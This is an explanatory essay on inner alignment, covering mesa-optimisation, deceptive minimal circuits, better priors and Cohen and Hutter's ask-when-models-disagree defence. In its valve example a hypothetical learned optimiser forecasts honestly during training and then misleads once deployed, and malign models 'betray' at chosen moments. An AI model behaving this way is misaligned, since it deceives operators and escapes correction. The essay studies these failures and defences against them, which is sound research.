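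Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyse mesa-optimisation, the case in which a trained model is itself an optimiser. They ask when training produces such a model, and how its objective will differ from the loss function it was trained on. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that they chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the optimisation happens one level below the optimisation engineers set up. He also called optimisation notoriously difficult to define, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is an optimiser.

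A network whose layers compared many possible moves and output the best one would be a learned optimiser in the same sense that a chess program is an optimiser. The term does not imply a separate creature inside the network.

Suppose a network forecasts what the power station robot's camera will show, and training has produced within it a search for forecasts that get the valve opened. During training, a bad forecast causes an update to the parameters that might remove the search, so accurate forecasts serve the goal best. Once training has ended and the robot is at the real valve, forecasting "no leak" serves the goal better. This requires the network to represent its own training, recognise when that training has ended, and have a goal that extends beyond the next forecast.

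Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute a related scenario, in which a part of the network that decides what to calculate next tries to take over the world to predict better. Such a part needs a model of what its choices affect, and in all its past experience they have affected only the rest of the calculation. A model limited to those effects is simpler than one that adds effects on the outside world, and it fits past experience equally well, so Cohen and Hutter expect the part to use the simpler model. This is a good argument about a part whose only goal is an accurate forecast, because nothing after the forecast matters to it. It is weaker for the valve example, where the optimiser's goal concerns what people do with the forecast.

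A learned optimiser would be harder to correct than a malign hypothesis in a mixture. In the earlier example, the valve's leak ruled out the agents' program, and the mixture switched to the honest program at once. A network with fixed parameters has no honest program to switch to, so it could make the same error at the next valve. Engineers would have to notice the error and retrain the network.

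Some critics ask whether this is just a failure to generalise beyond the training data. Hubinger agrees that it is one kind of generalisation failure. It differs from other kinds because the network would stay competent but use its competence for something other than what it was trained to do.

### Whether the smallest circuit can contain one

A learned optimiser uses computation to decide whether to predict honestly, so penalising computation might remove the optimiser. Theorists study a simplified version of this idea using Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates, such as AND and NOT, with no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

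In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", his word for a learned optimiser that predicts well only while that serves its goals. He was fairly convinced that Solomonoff induction has this problem, and blamed the unlimited computation it allows. He suspected that selecting only for efficiency would avoid the problem. For example, a circuit might use 10,000 gates to make forecasts and 500 more to work out whether accurate forecasts serve its goal. Replacing those 500 gates with a fixed "yes" would leave a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and can never switch to misleading forecasts, so the original circuit was not the smallest.

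The two sets of gates may be impossible to separate. In the extreme case, the circuit is so scrambled that no efficient procedure can find the gates that make the forecasts. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

Hubinger argued in 2019, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. He calls a circuit deceptive if there is at least one situation in which it behaves deceptively. His construction goes as follows:

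1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with a given average score on them works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and then runs that policy.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task. Each episode begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and never leaves it.
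4. Any circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score on the original tasks. A circuit that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 on three tasks, for example, scores 0.9 on the combination. The same circuit is therefore the smallest one that reaches the required score on the large task, and it is deceptive there too.

A commenter pointed out that the last step works for any property, not only deception, and doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches. The proof shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive, then the smallest circuit for some single task is too. Whether any smallest circuit is deceptive depends on Hubinger's assumptions that the circuit learns and that its learning sometimes goes wrong.

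Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all, since it could store the answers. Hubinger replied that stored answers take more gates with every new task, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each answer takes 1,000 gates and the learning procedure takes a million, learning takes fewer gates beyond 1,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a plain table would be larger than a learning procedure, but expected a collection of very good shortcuts to be smaller. He thought people use machine learning because they do not know the shortcuts, whereas the smallest circuit can use shortcuts that nobody has discovered. Neither of them could show which circuit would be smaller.

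The assumption that learning can go wrong is easier to accept, because the circuit has to search quickly and the quickest search may find a simple policy instead of an efficient one. The pressure for efficiency applies to the circuit but not to the policies it finds. Hubinger left open whether some training objective could apply that pressure to the policies too.

Neither Hubinger nor Christiano claimed that the result describes real networks. Hubinger wrote that his example does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. Christiano thought his question mattered little in itself, because nearly all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for instance by using the same parameters in many places. Their exchange still weakens the hope that a speed penalty alone could guarantee honest forecasts.

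### Giving the network a better prior

In 2020 Christiano suggested changing the prior instead of penalising computation. When the data don't settle a question, a network's answer depends on the patterns its design and training method favour. He treats this bias as the network's prior and thinks it is a poor one.

An agent inside a hypothesis can reason its way to a better prior, for example by discarding every hypothesis that fails to explain why the agent exists or in which its choices make no difference. Suppose this reasoning makes the true explanation 2^300 times as probable, and describing the agent takes 200 bits. Predicting through the agent then takes 100 fewer bits than predicting directly, so the agent gains most of the weight. These numbers are invented, but Xu's example of the language in which a detour is shorter than the direct route relies on the same comparison.

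Christiano proposed giving the system a prior so good that no agent inside it could gain by using a different one. He expected that keeping the poor prior and suppressing the agents would be difficult. He was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but considered it a large obstacle to any proof of safety.

He also outlined a way to build a better prior from human judgement. A candidate prior is a text Z that states background facts about the world. People rate how plausible the text is. They also judge, for each input x in the data, how probable the recorded outcome y would be if the text were true. Networks learn to copy both kinds of judgement, and a search looks for the text with the highest value of

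log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

In the power station example, the valve might leak whenever the pressure is high, according to one text, or at random one time in ten, according to another. Suppose people give the pressure text a probability of 2^(−12) and the random text 2^(−5). The data cover 100 openings with 10 leaks, all at high pressure. If the pressure text gives each actual outcome a probability of 95 per cent, its total code length is 12 + 7.4 = 19.4 bits. The random text's total is 5 + 46.9 = 51.9 bits, so the search picks the pressure text, and the robot uses it to forecast whether a new valve will leak.

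Each judgement concerns only one text or one record, so nobody has to read the whole data set. People can also inspect the chosen text. But the networks that copy the judgements are trained in the ordinary way, so they might contain learned optimisers themselves.

### Asking a human when the models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, try to make malign hypotheses harmless without removing them. Their design is for an imitator, a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator and does the following at each step:

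1. It weighs the models by their prior weight and by how well they predicted the demonstrator's past actions.
2. It ranks them and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For every possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
4. It picks an action with those probabilities. They may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

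Suppose the robot has kept two models, one honest and one malign, that have agreed on every step so far, so it has not asked the demonstrator anything. It must now choose whether to open the valve. The honest model gives "leave it closed" 95 per cent and "open it" 5 per cent, and the malign model gives the reverse. The robot takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, which is 5 per cent for both actions, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 90 per cent of the time. When the demonstrator leaves the valve closed, the malign model loses most of its weight.

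As long as the true model is among those kept, the robot's probability of opening the valve on its own initiative never exceeds the demonstrator's probability of opening it. A malign model can make the robot ask more questions but cannot make it act. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the result as a limit on what learned optimisers could accomplish. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*, propose a similar rule for reinforcement learning, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

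Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among those kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also limit the questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

Because the sum is finite, θ shrinks towards zero, but the limit on the sum is enormous. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true model survives with probability at least 99 per cent, and the limit is about 5 × 10^19. A robot that made a hundred decisions a second could ask about every one of them for 15 billion years without exceeding it.

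By a further theorem, events that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator acted all the time stay unlikely under the imitator. With the same figures, and over just one second of decisions, this guarantee covers only events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10^(−34,000,000), so it shows that protection exists in principle but provides no usable safety margin.

In a simulation, the imitator needed far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. It learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consisted of four yes-or-no features, and a client left if the choices clearly stopped matching that client's tastes. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the demonstrator. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run on average, or roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client ever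 left. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is above 10^50. None of the models had a goal, though, so the simulation did not test the defence against deception.

A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* described a case in which the robot would have to ask many questions. Suppose 999 malign models and one true model remain, and each malign model misbehaves at a different moment. Each question then eliminates only one malign model, so the robot needs 999 questions. Cohen replied that some moments are much better for betrayal than others, so many models would misbehave at the same time. If half of the remaining malign models misbehaved each time, ten questions would be enough.

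A second commenter sketched a method for predictable demonstrators. The number of questions it needs depends mainly on the total prior weight of the malign models divided by the weight of the true one. In the power station example, that ratio was 2^70, so the robot might need about 10^21 questions, which would take 37 trillion years at one per second. The defence is therefore practical only if malign models do not greatly outweigh the true one, and the malign prior argument is that they do.

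All the theorems assume that the model class contains the true model of the demonstrator. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes that this assumption is easier to satisfy for an imitator than for a predictor of the whole world, because the imitator's computer can be larger than the demonstrator it models. But Cohen and colleagues admit that in many settings the assumption is unrealistic and some mismatch will always remain. They also cannot say in general how to choose α, because this requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight.

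Ordinary training produces one network, so there are no ranked models to compare. Engineers can train several networks and have the system ask for help when the networks disagree, and Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which a similar rule made an imitator more robust. But a few networks with the same design and training data might all make the same error, and nothing ensures that at least one will predict correctly when an error would matter.

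### What experiments show

Trained networks contain learned procedures that adapt to new data, and Li and Teng treat a language model's adaptation to each new task as an inner level of learning. Hubinger counts any learning algorithm as a kind of optimisation, so by his definition such models may already be learned optimisers, though that alone doesn't give them a goal beyond prediction.

Some experiments suggest that networks can perform well without search. Mikulik and colleagues' coin-flip networks seem to have needed only counts, which have no objective, and Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks needed no explicit search. Both results show that good performance is weak evidence of an optimiser inside the network, but they do not show that larger networks with harder tasks would also perform well without one.

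None of these experiments tests the malign prior argument. Testing the looser claim would require a network with a goal that nobody had put there, and a situation in which misleading forecasts served that goal. Testing the strict claim would also require evidence that the network had reasoned about who was using it. The experiments described here are a small selection, and they were not chosen through a systematic search of work from 2025 and 2026, so more direct studies of learned optimisation may exist.

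Li and Teng's bounds for rare environments allow a network with a low average test loss to be badly wrong at the valve, so a low loss does not rule out malign forecasts. The bad forecasts in their construction have no purpose, because Li and Teng included them only to prove a bound. A network trained on too few leaks could make the same error as one whose forecasts are aimed at having the valve open. To distinguish the two, engineers would have to check whether the error depends on its effects, for example by testing the network in situations where a wrong forecast would achieve nothing.

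### Whether the argument matters in practice

One commenter on nostalgebraist's post thinks the malign prior is irrelevant to real systems. In his view, it concerns abstract designs in which people write each part by hand, including a crude module that works out which universe the system is in. He thinks a system that grew out of a language model would reason about such questions more like people do, and could set aside explanations that contain manipulators.

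Another participant replied that the argument is an extreme case of a common problem, in which a badly specified prior leads to unexpected behaviour. His everyday example is a game-playing program that estimates the value of each position. If its prior is too weak, the program can overfit and overvalue some local advantage. He also thinks the argument illustrates how an optimiser can arise inside another system, which he expects to matter a great deal in practice.

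Cohen and Hutter reject the argument for networks that learn to imitate people, even very advanced ones. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a network that did would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. They also agree with the critics who expect a direct program to be simpler than one that contains agents. They add that if the agents did give the simpler explanation, people should believe that such agents produce people's own experiences too.

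Their point about imitation shows what successful training would produce, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a disaster. But a network could still imitate people well in nearly every situation and fail in a rare one. The reply about a common fault is correct that poor priors cause errors in ordinary systems. However, the game-playing program errs wherever it has little data, while the malign prior argument requires errors that occur when they serve a goal.
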